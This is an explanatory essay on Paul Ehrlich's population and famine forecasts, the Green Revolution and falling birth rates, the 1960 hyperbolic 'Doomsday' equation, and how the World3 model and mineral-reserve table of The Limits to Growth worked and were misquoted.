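But the disclaimer itself contains a forecast. Ehrlich wrote that the stories showed "the kinds of disasters that will occur" as the world entered "the famine decades". He also challenged readers to invent a more optimistic future than his third story. In that story, the United States abandons India and Egypt, the Pope approves of contraception, and as many as half a billion people starve before "the major die-back" ends in about 1985. The real 1985 was far better than the best future he offered, which counts against his judgement even though it doesn't refute a stated forecast.

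The same caution applies to "Eco-Catastrophe!", a 1969 magazine piece that imagines the oceans dying in 1979. Lists of Ehrlich's predictions sometimes quote it. Author Wars' *Eco-Catastrophe!*, a catalogue entry, classes the piece as short fiction and records reprints in anthologies such as *Best SF: 1969* and *Nightmare Age*. Ehrlich surely meant it as a warning, but a date in a science fiction story is weak evidence of what he expected.

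### Remarks to reporters and audiences

Ehrlich was less careful when he spoke than when he wrote. His most extreme numerical forecast was that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death. Lists of failed predictions usually credit it to the April 1970 issue of *Mademoiselle*, a women's magazine. In the usual wording, the death rate would rise "until" that many people were starving each year, so he may have meant that the toll would reach this level during the decade, not start there. Either reading is absurd, because at the 1968 death rate about 42 million people died each year from all causes. Ten years at the stated rate would have killed between 1 and 2 billion people, out of fewer than 4 billion.

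*Paul Ehrlich's Cloud of Blue Steam*, a blog post, attributes the "cloud of blue steam" sentence to the New York Times of 10 August 1969. The attribution is plausible, because *Environmental History* quotes a description of Ehrlich by that newspaper's reporter Robert Reinhold from the same year. The sentence begins with "unless we are extremely lucky", so it allows a small chance of escape. The CBS remark about "the end" has no such condition. Ehrlich explained that he meant an utter breakdown in the planet's capacity to support humanity, so he was not predicting extinction, but nothing like that breakdown had occurred by 1985.

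The England remark is the most poorly sourced. *Environmental History* presents it as a statement from *The Population Bomb*, without a page number. The more usual account is that Ehrlich told an audience of British biologists around 1971 that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. That is a forecast with a probability of one-half, which a single outcome cannot refute, though even odds were still foolish. The New York Times columnist Clyde Haberman pointed out in 2015 that England still existed, as did India.

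The case against Ehrlich's forecasts would be almost as strong without the quotations marked with an asterisk. The two sentences in the prologue are sufficient evidence because they are authentic, Ehrlich had time to revise them, and they were wrong by a large factor.

### What held up

Ehrlich was right that world population would keep growing fast, and it has risen from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 8.3 billion today. He was also right that the many children then alive in poor countries would soon have children of their own, so that births would rise even where families were getting smaller. He knew that birth rates fall as countries industrialise, but he failed to foresee that most poor countries would follow. Reason reports that fertility in more than half of all countries is now below the 2.1 births per woman that keep a population steady, and that the UN expects world population to peak at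 just over 10 billion around 2080.

Several of Ehrlich's environmental warnings look better than his famine forecast. He wrote that the pesticide DDT might be bringing meat-eating birds to a critical stage, four years before the United States banned most uses of it. He also worried about lead from petrol, decades before the last country stopped selling leaded fuel for cars. He expected the California condor to go extinct soon, and only 22 were left in 1982. The species survived because biologists captured the remaining birds and bred them, and there are now more than 500. Ehrlich also warned that a new virus could spread quickly around a crowded, connected world. HIV and Covid-19 have since done so, though neither approached the 500 million deaths he thought conceivable.

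Ehrlich deserves credit for bringing climate change to a mass audience in 1968, but he didn't forecast whether the planet would warm or cool. He noted that burning fossil fuels had raised carbon dioxide in the air by about 15 percent in a century, and explained that this would trap heat. He also thought that dust and aircraft trails might cool the planet, and said that nobody could yet predict the overall result. He wrote that a few degrees of warming might melt the polar ice and raise the sea by 250 feet. Melting all the world's ice would raise it by roughly that much, but would take many centuries at least. Carbon dioxide is now more than 50 percent above its pre-industrial level, and the planet has warmed.

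Biodiversity is a harder case, in which Ehrlich's concern has held up better than his language. He deliberately said little about vanishing species in the book because most Americans "clearly don't give a damn". He later made extinction a central theme, and in 2017 he promoted the claim that the world was facing "biological annihilation". In response, Reason cites a 2025 study by University of Arizona ecologists, which found that extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since slowed. The study is good evidence against an accelerating rate of extinction, but weaker evidence about species that are still alive in much smaller numbers, like the condor in 1982.

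### The Ehrlichs' defence

Forty years after *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) concluded in *The Population Bomb Revisited* that the book's basic message was "even more important today". They regretted the title, which they thought had led people to see Paul Ehrlich as interested only in human numbers. They called the book's imagined histories their biggest tactical error and admitted that these were far off, especially in timing. They also wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it was "much too optimistic about the future".

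Part of their case is Ehrlich's 2009 suggestion that between 200 and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, which would make "hundreds of millions" literally true. Most of these deaths would be from chronic malnutrition and related diseases, not from famine. Counting them is fair, since Ehrlich had pointed out in the book that starving people often die of something else. But the total covers about forty years instead of ten or twenty, and it averages 5 to 7 million deaths a year. In 1968 Ehrlich had cited an estimate that 3.5 million people were already starving to death each year, and had called that "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. World population nearly doubled in between, so even on his own figures, the risk that any one person would die of hunger barely rose, if it rose at all, whereas he had forecast a huge increase.

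The Ehrlichs also argued that warnings like theirs had prompted people to act. This defence conflicts with the prologue, where Ehrlich wrote that crash programs could not prevent the famines. His last chapter is less fatalistic ("If I'm right, we will save the world"), but that contradicts the prologue. If action could prevent the famines, the prologue was wrong when he wrote it, and if it could not, he cannot credit action for their absence.

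The claim that the book was too optimistic is harder to test because it shifts attention away from Ehrlich's definite forecasts. It is true of climate change, which he covered in a couple of pages, but not of food, mortality or the fate of India, where he made those forecasts. Supporters have a better argument in Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 for his part in the Green Revolution. Borlaug had every reason to be proud of the new crops, but in his Nobel lecture he agreed with Ehrlich that they had brought only a temporary reprieve and that population growth also had to slow, though he did not think it was too late.

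Ehrlich made some concessions about his forecasts, but they were small relative to his errors. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) reports the common complaint, which is slightly too strong, that he never acknowledged that his catastrophic predictions might have been premature or wrong. In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, an interview given forty years after the book, he said that the Green Revolution had been "more successful than we expected" and that there was more food as a result. At 90, he told an interviewer for Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* that he would give some things in the book "different emphasis", and added that a scientist who believes exactly the same things after 50 years must work in a dull field. When the journalist Dan Gardner interviewed him at length about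 his early books, the only outright mistake he admitted was failing to foresee the destruction of the rain forests.

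## Why did the predicted famines not happen?

Harvests in poor countries grew faster, and women there had fewer children, than Ehrlich expected. When *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968, Indian farmers were harvesting the country's largest wheat crop to date, and the growth rate of world population had already peaked.

### The new wheat and rice

Nitrogen fertiliser gave traditional tall wheat longer stalks and heavier ears, so the plants fell over in wind or rain, which farmers call lodging. In Mexico, where Norman Borlaug had been breeding wheat since the 1940s, lodging limited yields to about 4.5 tons per hectare. In 1954 his team began crossing Mexican wheat with Norin 10, a very short Japanese variety. According to Borlaug's 1970 Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, the best of the resulting semi-dwarf wheats could yield 9 tons per hectare in ideal conditions.

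The shorter stem could hold up a heavier ear, and it let the plant put more of its growth into grain. Cereals grow tall in response to hormones called gibberellins. *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops* explains that semi-dwarf rice makes less of the active hormone, while semi-dwarf wheat has a mutation that stops the hormone from lengthening the stem.

The new varieties needed fertiliser to show their advantage. Borlaug estimated that each kilogram of nitrogen added 10 kilograms of grain to a tall wheat crop and 20 to 25 to a semi-dwarf one. The new varieties also needed water, because a crop in dry soil can't use much nitrogen. Most of the early gains therefore came on irrigated land. Punjab had water from a large new dam, and its government bought 90,000 diesel pump sets, according to Frontline's *1966*. Across India, farmers sank about 70,000 private wells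 in the 1969-70 season.

Mexican wheat grew well in India, despite the different day lengths, because of how Borlaug had bred it. To save time, he had grown two generations a year, one near sea level in northern Mexico and one in the highlands ten degrees further south. Only plants that tolerated both places survived his selection, and these also did well in Asia. Indian scientists tested them in 1963. The government imported 250 tons of seed in 1965 and 18,000 tons in 1966, and it guaranteed farmers a price for their grain.

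The Reserve Bank of India's *Agricultural Production* gives these harvests, in millions of tons:

| Crop year | Wheat | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| 1964-65 | 12.3 | 39.3 |
| 1965-66 | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| 1966-67 | 11.4 | 30.4 |
| 1967-68 | 16.5 | 37.6 |
| 1970-71 | 23.8 | 42.2 |
| 1980-81 | 36.3 | 53.6 |

Drought ruined the harvests of 1965-66 and 1966-67, so some recovery was likely with any seed. Rice gives a rough idea of how much, because the first semi-dwarf rice was poorly suited to India's monsoon climate. By 1970-71 the rice harvest was only 7 percent above its 1964-65 level, while the wheat harvest had nearly doubled. Ehrlich attributed the recovery to lucky weather, which explains the rice harvest fairly well but the wheat harvest poorly. The extra wheat came from more land as well as better yields. According to MacroScan's *All India Index numbers of Area, Production & Yield of Wheat*,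 yield rose by 43 percent over those six years and the area under wheat by 36 percent. The harvest of pulses, an important source of protein for poor Indians, did not grow.

Ehrlich could have given the new seeds more weight in 1968. Mexico had grown all its own wheat since 1956, after importing more than half of it in the early 1940s, and India had already placed its largest order of the seeds. But nobody had yet shown that a country as large and poor as India could repeat Mexico's success. West Pakistan became self-sufficient in wheat in 1968, two years earlier than even Borlaug and his colleagues had predicted.

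### How much did the seeds matter?

Harvest figures can't show what would have happened without the new varieties, since farmers were also getting more fertiliser, roads and credit. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates the varieties' effect from differences in when crops were improved. International research centres released improved wheat and rice in 1965, but most improved beans, millet and root crops came in the 1980s or later. The paper compares yields of crops with and without improved varieties in the same country and year, across 90 developing countries. Weather or policy that affected all of a country's crops alike could not distort this comparison. The paper then uses each country's original mix of crops to estimate its potential gain. Countries that relied on wheat gained early, while those that relied on cassava, including much of central Africa,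 gained little and only later.

"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" found that the new crop varieties raised food crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income in the developing world in 2010 would have been 17 percent lower. If it had never come, income might have been only half what it was, although the paper describes this figure as very uncertain.

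Their population result contradicts Malthus, who expected extra food to produce extra people. They estimate that a ten-year delay in the seeds' arrival would have added 223 million people to the developing world by 2010, because higher yields raised incomes and people with higher incomes had fewer children. The study does not estimate how many people would have starved. Rich countries had grain to spare, so a poorer India might have survived on imports, at least for a while. The study is therefore good evidence that the seeds made poor countries much richer, but weaker evidence that Ehrlich's famines would have happened without them.

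### Why birth rates fell

The average woman had about five children until 1965 and has 2.2 today. Large families had not always led to rapid population growth. European women before 1790 had between 4.5 and 6.2 children on average, but so many of the children died that the population barely grew. Growth speeds up when better health keeps more children alive and parents go on having as many as before. It slows again when parents start having fewer. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition, and it implies that the population explosion Ehrlich saw was a temporary result of falling death rates.

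Parents who expect their children to survive do not need to have extra ones in case some die. Schooling also lowers births, because educated women can earn more and so give up more income by staying at home, and because they are more likely to use contraception and to keep their children healthy. Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* describes a trial in western Kenya in which help with school costs reduced teenage pregnancies, and a study of free primary schooling in Nigeria in which each extra year of education meant 0.26 fewer early births per woman. Contraception mostly helps couples have only as many children as they want, so it speeds up the fall in births once people want smaller families.

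Fertility can fall very fast. Britain took 95 years to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three, while Iran took ten and China took eleven, before the one-child policy. By 1968, fertility had already fallen quickly in Japan, Taiwan and Korea, but someone who knew only the European record would have had good reason to expect a slow decline.

World population growth peaked at 2.2 or 2.3 percent a year in 1963 or 1964, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023), and is now 0.9 percent. Ehrlich could hardly have known that growth had peaked, because the rate was still about 2.1 percent in 1970 and a few years of slightly slower growth would have looked like noise. He is more to blame for rejecting the idea that poor countries would follow richer ones toward slower growth, since demographers already expected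 growth to slow.

Nobody can yet fully explain why births have fallen. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes a paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think humanity's birth rate has probably fallen below replacement level. They find that births have fallen most outside rich countries and among women with little money or schooling, a pattern that none of the usual explanations can account for. Schooling must be part of the explanation, but it clearly isn't all of it.

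### The equation that reached infinity

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published a paper that gave a date for the end of population growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They began with the ordinary equation for exponential growth. They then supposed that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so that a larger population masters its environment better and grows by a higher percentage each year. When they fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, they got

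N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes about half of the time that remains, so the doublings crowd together and the population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87. That is the middle of November 2026, and they chose Friday the 13th, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years.

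The paper was partly a joke, but its equation fit two thousand years of population data well, with a typical error of 7 percent. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, which uses data up to 2023, also finds a hyperbolic phase beginning around 1700, and its curve reaches infinity in 2030. Real population was slightly ahead of the 1960 curve for a time. In 1990 there were about 5.3 billion people, while the equation gives 5.0 billion. For 2020 the equation gives nearly 27 billion, more than three times the true number. The date at which the 1960 curve reaches infinity passed last month, with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to DeGeurin.

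TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) dates the equation's failure to the mid-1960s, when the growth rate stopped rising as the population grew. Population totals alone still appeared to fit the equation for another 25 years. By 1990 it required growth of 2.7 percent a year and rising, while the real rate was below 2 percent and falling.

Extrapolation of this kind ignores what causes population growth. For most of history, more people produced more ideas and more food, which kept more children alive. The same progress later gave parents reasons to have fewer children. World population data from before 1958 could not have revealed this change, because it had not yet happened worldwide. It had happened in individual countries, however, so a forecaster could have learned more from studying France or Japan than from adding a twenty-fifth estimate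 to the curve.

Ehrlich's estimate of population growth over the next few decades was close, but he was wrong about food. Von Foerster and his colleagues made nearly the opposite mistake. They thought technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren "will not starve to death. They will be squeezed to death." They were right about food but wrong about births. The 1960 paper was more careful than Ehrlich in one respect, because its subtitle made the prediction conditional: population would approach infinity if it grew as it had over the last two millennia. To prevent that, von Foerster and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a system of controlling births that would hold families to just above two children. The world average has since fallen to about that number without such a system.

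### Did the warning prevent the famines?

Ehrlich's forecast was self-defeating only if people acted on it in time to prevent the famines. The Green Revolution helped prevent them, but it began too early for Ehrlich to have prompted it. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), a post on a sceptics' blog, compares the missing famines to the Y2K bug, the date error that threatened computers in 2000. Programmers spent years fixing the bug, little went wrong, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem. The post is right that the Green Revolution was also a deliberate effort whose success made the danger easy to forget, but it does not credit Ehrlich with that effort.

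Borlaug's programme in Mexico began in 1943, five years before even Vogt and Osborn published their warnings. The International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines in 1960. In 1964, India's agriculture minister approved a thousand demonstration plots on small farms, and the 18,000 tons of seed arrived in 1966. *The Population Bomb* can't have caused any of this, because it wasn't published until 1968.

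American food aid to India also predated The Population Bomb. It began in the 1950s and peaked in 1966, when President Johnson was releasing it in small instalments to press India to spend more on farming. If Washington had taken Ehrlich's advice and stopped the aid, famine would have been more likely.

Family planning is the only one of the three that the book could have affected much. India had started a national programme in 1952, and the US Congress set aside money for family planning abroad in 1967, but spending grew a great deal after Ehrlich became famous in 1970. He may well have helped to raise that spending, including on programmes that turned coercive. But the increase came too late to explain why the famines he forecast did not happen, because most of the people who needed food in the 1970s had already been born. World population growth slowed from about 2.1 percent a year in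 1970 to about 1.8 percent in 1980. Even if the book had caused that entire slowdown, and all of it had come at once in 1970, it would have reduced the number of people to feed in 1980 by about 3 percent.

A broader version of the defence is more plausible. Decades of worry about hunger, which Ehrlich inherited, probably helped prevent it. Gollin and colleagues write that donors paid for the early research out of humanitarian concern and fear of communist revolution, and that they concentrated on countries that seemed at risk of famine. This is a reason to credit the people who worried in the 1940s and 1950s and funded plant breeding, but it does not justify Ehrlich's 1968 forecast, made after the work was done, that no crash programme could succeed.

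### Did the new seeds only buy time?

Borlaug said in 1970 that the Green Revolution had given humanity "a breathing space" of about three decades, if countries made full use of it. Ehrlich never stopped believing that catastrophe had only been postponed. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that there are already more people than the planet can support in the long run.

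There is good evidence that some of the gains came from using up resources. Satellite measurements show that north-western India lost about 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008, mostly to irrigation. Each year Punjab pumps out more than one and a half times the groundwater that rain and canals replace. Policy is partly to blame, because the state gives farmers free electricity for their pumps and the government buys their rice, which needs a lot of water for a crop grown in a dry region. Irrigation without drainage has also left salt in the soil. The geneticist M. S. Swaminathan, who led India's wheat programme, warned of both dangers in January 1968, before the first great harvest.

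The effect on the climate is harder to judge. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas or coal, and fields treated with it give off nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas. The fertiliser's production and use together account for roughly 2 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. But farmers would have needed far more land if yields had stayed low. At 1963 yields, India's 2013 wheat crop would have taken at least 100 million hectares instead of 29 million, and clearing forest to grow it would have released a great deal of carbon. Gollin and colleagues find that the new varieties slightly reduced the total area of farmland in developing countries, which supports Borlaug's view that they spared land.

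Borlaug's three decades ended around 2000, and harvests have kept growing. India produced 117.5 million tons of wheat in 2024-25, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Agricultural Production* (2025). That is nearly ten times the 1964-65 crop, for a population about three times as large. More importantly, population growth slowed, which is what Borlaug had wanted the time for. Extra time helps much less if population will double again every 33 years than if it will level off at about 10 billion. Farmers in Punjab still have to find a way to grow food with less water, and some will probably have to stop growing rice.

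## What did the Limits to Growth model calculate?

Ehrlich based his forecasts on a few years of harvest figures and his own judgement. The scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* came from World3, a set of equations that a computer worked through step by step from 1900 to 2100. The dates that critics often quote against the book, such as 1992 for the end of oil, came from a table of mineral reserves in an earlier chapter, not from World3.

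### Stocks, flows and feedback

World3 tracks stocks and flows. A stock is the amount of something at a given moment, like the water in a bath, and flows are the rates at which it fills or drains. Births add to the stock of people and deaths reduce it. Investment adds to the stock of industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, and wear reduces it. Mining drains the stock of nonrenewable resources, and nothing refills it. Factories and farms add pollution, which nature slowly breaks down. Food, the fifth main variable, depends on how much land farmers cultivate and how much capital, such as tractors and fertiliser, they use on it.

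The computer begins with the stocks of 1900, works out the flows that follow from them, updates the stocks and repeats. Each stock also affects the flows of the others. Meadows and colleagues wrote about a hundred such links into the model and fitted them to data where they could. For example, Americans had used more steel and copper as they grew richer, but the rise was levelling off, and the team assumed that the rest of the world would follow the same curve. They also assumed that birth rates fall a generation or two after industry grows, so the model includes the demographic transition, though a slower one than the world has had.

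Some links in the model were guesses. Nobody had global data on how pollution shortens lives, so the team assumed that ten times the then-current level would do almost no harm and a hundred times would do a great deal. They tried other curves, and the general pattern of the results stayed the same.

A feedback loop is a chain of causal links that returns to its starting point. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, factories produce goods, including machines for new factories, so industry grows exponentially. Industrial output grew by 7 percent a year in the 1960s, a rate that doubles it every ten years. A balancing loop resists a change. When the population grows, there is less food per person, which raises the death rate and brings the population back down. Growth continues as long as the reinforcing loops are stronger than the balancing ones.

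Whether growth in World3 ends gently or badly depends mostly on delays. A newborn takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and a carcinogen can take 20 years to make someone ill. The team illustrated the problem with the pesticide DDT. If the world had begun a gradual thirty-year phase-out in 1970, the amount in fish would have kept rising for 11 years and would not have fallen back to its 1970 level until 1995. If the balancing loops act this late, population and industry pass the limit before they slow down. They may also damage whatever supports them and so lower the limit, as deer do when they overgraze their range. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's four authors, told New Scientist that these delays were "the fundamental scientific message" of the study and that even its fans had missed it (MacKenzie 2012, *Doomsday book*).

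World3 has one world population, one resource that represents every metal and fuel, and one class of long-lived pollutants. It leaves out countries, trade and wars. The team wanted the model only to show whether growth would level off, oscillate or collapse.

### The standard run

For the standard run, the team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. They considered this optimistic, since it was eight times the figure for known oil reserves. The collapse begins when extracting those resources takes a growing share of industrial capital. According to *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008), a working paper from Australia's national science agency, that share stays at 5 percent until nearly half of the original resources are gone. It then rises as miners turn to poorer and less accessible deposits,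 and reaches 60 percent by the time only a quarter of the resources is left.

Capital that goes into mines and wells can't go into new factories. Investment eventually falls below the rate at which old factories wear out, and industrial output per person peaks in roughly the 2010s. Farmers depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, so food per person starts to fall at about the same time. Health services decline too, and the death rate then rises. Population keeps growing for a while because so many people are young, then peaks around 2030 and falls steeply. These dates are rough readings from the book's graph. Turner places the collapse of the whole system around the middle of the century.

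The team also wrote, though few critics or admirers mention it, that the model was valid only up to the point on each graph where growth ends and collapse begins. World3 assumes that people keep choosing between goods, services and children as they did while the economy was growing, which people in a collapsing economy surely would not do. The falling part of each curve is therefore a poor guide to how many people would die, or how fast.

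### Changing the assumptions

The world might have more resources than the team assumed in the standard run, so they also ran the model with a larger supply. They then added other improvements, most of them starting in the simulated year 1975.

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled resources | Twice the stock of resources | Pollution rises sharply, raises the death rate and cuts harvests |
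| Abundant energy | Doubled resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new materials by three-quarters | No resource shortage, but pollution stops growth |
| Pollution control | Abundant energy, and three-quarters less pollution per unit of output | Farmland runs out and food shortage stops growth |
| Higher yields | Pollution control, and twice the harvest from every hectare | Industry grows until pollution stops it again |
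| Birth control | Pollution control, and no unwanted births | The food shortage comes about 20 years later |
| All technologies | Pollution control, higher yields and birth control together | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution end growth before 2100 |
| Stable population | Births equal deaths, with no new technology | Industry grows faster, then runs short of resources |
| Stabilised world | Two-child families, industrial output per person held near its 1975 level, and less waste and pollution | No collapse by 2100 |
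| Late stabilisation | The policies of the stabilised world, starting in 2000 | Resources run down severely and the stable state does not last |

The technology runs fail because the team gave each technology a single large improvement and let industry keep growing. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter offsets a fourfold rise in output, but industry growing at 7 percent a year quadruples in 20 years. In the run with higher yields, industry ends up producing four times as much and pollution returns to its old level. A world that kept improving its technology every year would do better, and the team's failure to model this became one of the economists' main complaints.

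In the strictest version of the stabilised world, births equal deaths from 1975 and industrial capital stops growing in 1990, but people are not especially poor. Average income settles at about $1,800 a year in the money of the time, which was three times the world average, about the same as the European average and half the American one. People also have more than twice as much food as in 1970 and live to nearly 70 on average. The team admitted that fixing births and investment by decree was an experimental device, "not necessarily a political recommendation", and that the model could not show how to reach such a state.

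In the World3 run that delays stabilisation by 25 years, the world consumes about as many resources during the delay as it does over the 125 years from 1975 to 2100 in the run where stabilisation begins at once. MacKenzie reports that the surviving members of the team have since given up on new versions of the model, because no plausible assumptions avoid overshoot from present conditions.

### The table of mineral reserves

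*The Limits to Growth* listed the world's known reserves of 19 metals and fuels, using figures mostly from the US Bureau of Mines. For each, it gave the number of years the reserves would last at the current rate of use, which it called the static index. Chromium had 775 million tons of reserves and miners extracted 1.85 million tons a year, so its static index was about 420 years.

But the use of chromium was growing by 2.6 percent a year, so the reserves would run out sooner. If annual use starts at 1 unit and grows continuously at a rate *r*, total use after *t* years comes to (e^(rt) − 1)/r. Known reserves equal *s* units, where *s* is the static index. Setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives

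t = ln(rs + 1) / r

For chromium, *rs* is 0.026 × 420, or 10.92. The natural logarithm of 11.92 is 2.478, and dividing by 0.026 gives about 95 years. For petroleum, *s* was 31 years and *r* was 0.039, so *rs* is 1.209, and ln(2.209)/0.039 is about 20 years.

The team knew that prospectors would find more, so they repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves. Chromium then lasts 154 years and petroleum 50. Five times as much oil lasts only two and a half times as long, because most of it is used in the last few years, when consumption is highest. Doubling reserves of any size adds at most the time it takes consumption to double, which is about 27 years for chromium.

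The same formula helps explain the standard run. A stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use lasts only 60, until 2030, if use grows by 4 percent a year. Doubling the stock adds only 16 years, which is why the extra resources in World3 postponed trouble so little.

The formula is also very sensitive to the growth rate. If oil consumption had grown by 1 percent a year instead of 3.9, five times the known reserves would have lasted about 94 years, not 50. The team showed that fast exponential growth in consumption exhausts even a large reserve quickly, but they had no special reason to think that the fast growth would continue.

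The Limits to Growth didn't present the formula as its best estimate either, and it included a separate model of chromium that accounted for ore grades, mining technology, rising prices and the switch to other metals. In that model, chromium use rises, peaks and declines, and mining practically stops after 125 years because the remaining ore costs too much to extract. Doubling the reserves extends this to 145 years. Critics are therefore wrong to say that the team never considered prices, although World3 itself represents scarcity mainly as a growing need for capital.

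### How the table became a forecast

In 1989 the journalist Ronald Bailey attacked *The Limits to Growth* in Forbes. According to Resilience's *Cassandra's curse*, he said the book had predicted that the world would run out of gold by 1981, petroleum by 1992 and several other materials by 1993, all "at 1972 rates of growth". The table below compares his dates with the book's figures.

| Material | Years at constant use | Annual growth of use | Years with growing use | Years with five times the reserves | Bailey's date |
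|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 | 1981 |
| Mercury | 13 | 2.6% | 13 | 41 | 1985 |
| Tin | 17 | 1.1% | 15 | 61 | 1987 |
| Zinc | 23 | 2.9% | 18 | 50 | 1990 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 | 1992 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 | 1993 |
| Lead | 26 | 2.0% | 21 | 64 | 1993 |
| Natural gas | 38 | 4.7% | 22 | 49 | 1993 |

Bailey's dates are 1972 plus the number of years each resource would last with growing use, except that natural gas should be 1994. His list also repeats an apparent error in The Limits to Growth, which gives mercury 13 years although the formula yields 11. Bailey's date for mercury is 1985, 13 years after 1972.

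Bailey kept the calculation's condition that use would go on growing at the old rate but left out the condition that nobody would find any more of the material. He also ignored the figures for fivefold reserves. In written testimony to Congress, Bailey (2004) restored the word "known" but said that the authors had "expected" these growth rates. He also moved all the dates to 1992, when known supplies of oil, natural gas, copper, gold, tin and zinc would supposedly be "completely exhausted". A few years later a newspaper columnist left out both conditions, listed the same six materials in Bailey's order, and said that the book had them "completely gone by 1992". The Tyee (2008), a Canadian news site, pointed out that the book contains no such statement. In an essay for HumanProgress, Boudry still says that the Club of Rome predicted resources would be exhausted "within a few decades".

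Bailey's testimony also contains the best reason not to read the table as a forecast. Mining companies look for new deposits when their known reserves run low, he explained, much as a householder shops when the larder is nearly empty. In 1970, known reserves would have lasted 36 years for copper, 23 for zinc and 26 for lead at that year's rate of use. In 2004 the figures were 33, 25 and 23, so three decades of mining had hardly changed them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats such figures as a countdown, and the MIT team came close to doing so.

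The misreading predates Bailey. Turner traces it to a 1972 New York Times review by three economists, which reported as one of the book's findings that reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials would be exhausted within 40 years. He objects that the book clearly attributes this to the Bureau of Mines. That only partly defends the book, because the Bureau supplied the reserves and growth rates, but the team calculated the shorter lifetimes.

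Turner also complains that later critics, including Lomborg in 2001, quoted the depletion times that assumed growing use and ignored the longer ones that also assumed fivefold reserves. He is right that this was selective, but the longer figures would also have failed as forecasts. Counting from 1972, gold would have run out in 2001 and oil in 2022. The proper defence is that the team were showing how exponential growth in use depletes any fixed stock.

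Donella Meadows (2012) gave that defence herself in a 1995 newspaper column that her institute later posted online. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook had just written that *The Limits to Growth* "projected that petroleum would be exhausted by the 1990s". She replied that the book made "if, then" statements, some of them "spectacularly optimistic", and that none had oil running out by the 1990s. She doubted that careless reading could explain the mistake, because nobody ever misread the book in the other direction and accused the team of being too optimistic.

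She had met Easterbrook a few years earlier and asked him how to stop the story. Easterbrook, who later repeated it himself, told her that journalists looked up old articles in a computer database, so every repetition made another more likely. All she could do was wait for the next one and then get a correction into the same database.

### Collapse by 2000

The claim that the book predicted a general collapse by 2000 is harder to trace. The book never gives that date, and population, food and industry are all still growing in 2000 in the standard run. Yet Turner found the claim in scientific journals, teaching materials and newspapers. It even appeared in a 2002 report by the United Nations Environment Programme, which had no motive to discredit the book.

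MacKenzie connects the myth with the Bureau of Mines' figure of 31 years of oil, which would have lasted from 1970 to 2001. This seems plausible because collapse follows the depletion of resources in the standard run, so a reader who took the table as a timetable for depletion would expect collapse at about the same time. The team also wrote a lot about the year 2000 in other contexts. They warned of "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the need for land per person stayed the same, and they quoted a government report's forecast that silver, tin and uranium would be scarce by the turn of the century.

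Critics have also attributed other dates for collapse to the book. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in 1992 that the book described modern society as "doomed to perish by the 1980s". A 2001 textbook on sustainable development said such models predicted the end of humanity and most other life by about 2195, but World3 stops in 2100 and never reduces the population to zero. The Wilson Quarterly's date of 2010 is the most defensible, because industrial output per person in the standard run peaks around then, although that peak is still well short of a collapse.

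### Where the authors invited it

The Limits to Growth made a dated population forecast, so Donella Meadows's claim that the book "makes no absolute predictions" is not quite true. The book said there was "no possibility" of population levelling off before 2000, and that barring a sharp rise in deaths the world could look forward to about 7 billion people in 30 years. Population did keep growing, but the forecast was too high by almost a billion.

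*The Limits to Growth* described its mineral figures less carefully than it calculated them. It defined the figure for growing use as the "probable lifetime" of a resource if growth continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. Both statements include the condition, but the words "probable" and "actually" make the results sound like expectations. The figures for fivefold reserves appeared right beside these shorter ones in a ten-column table, and readers who wanted a striking number chose a shorter one.

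On a single page of its chapter on technology, *The Limits to Growth* mixes claims about its model with claims about the world. The page begins with a reminder that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". A few lines later, the team put their main conclusion in italics, that the basic behaviour of "the world system" is exponential growth followed by collapse. They had demonstrated this for the World3 model, but the italicised sentence is about the world, so a reader could reasonably take it as a prediction.

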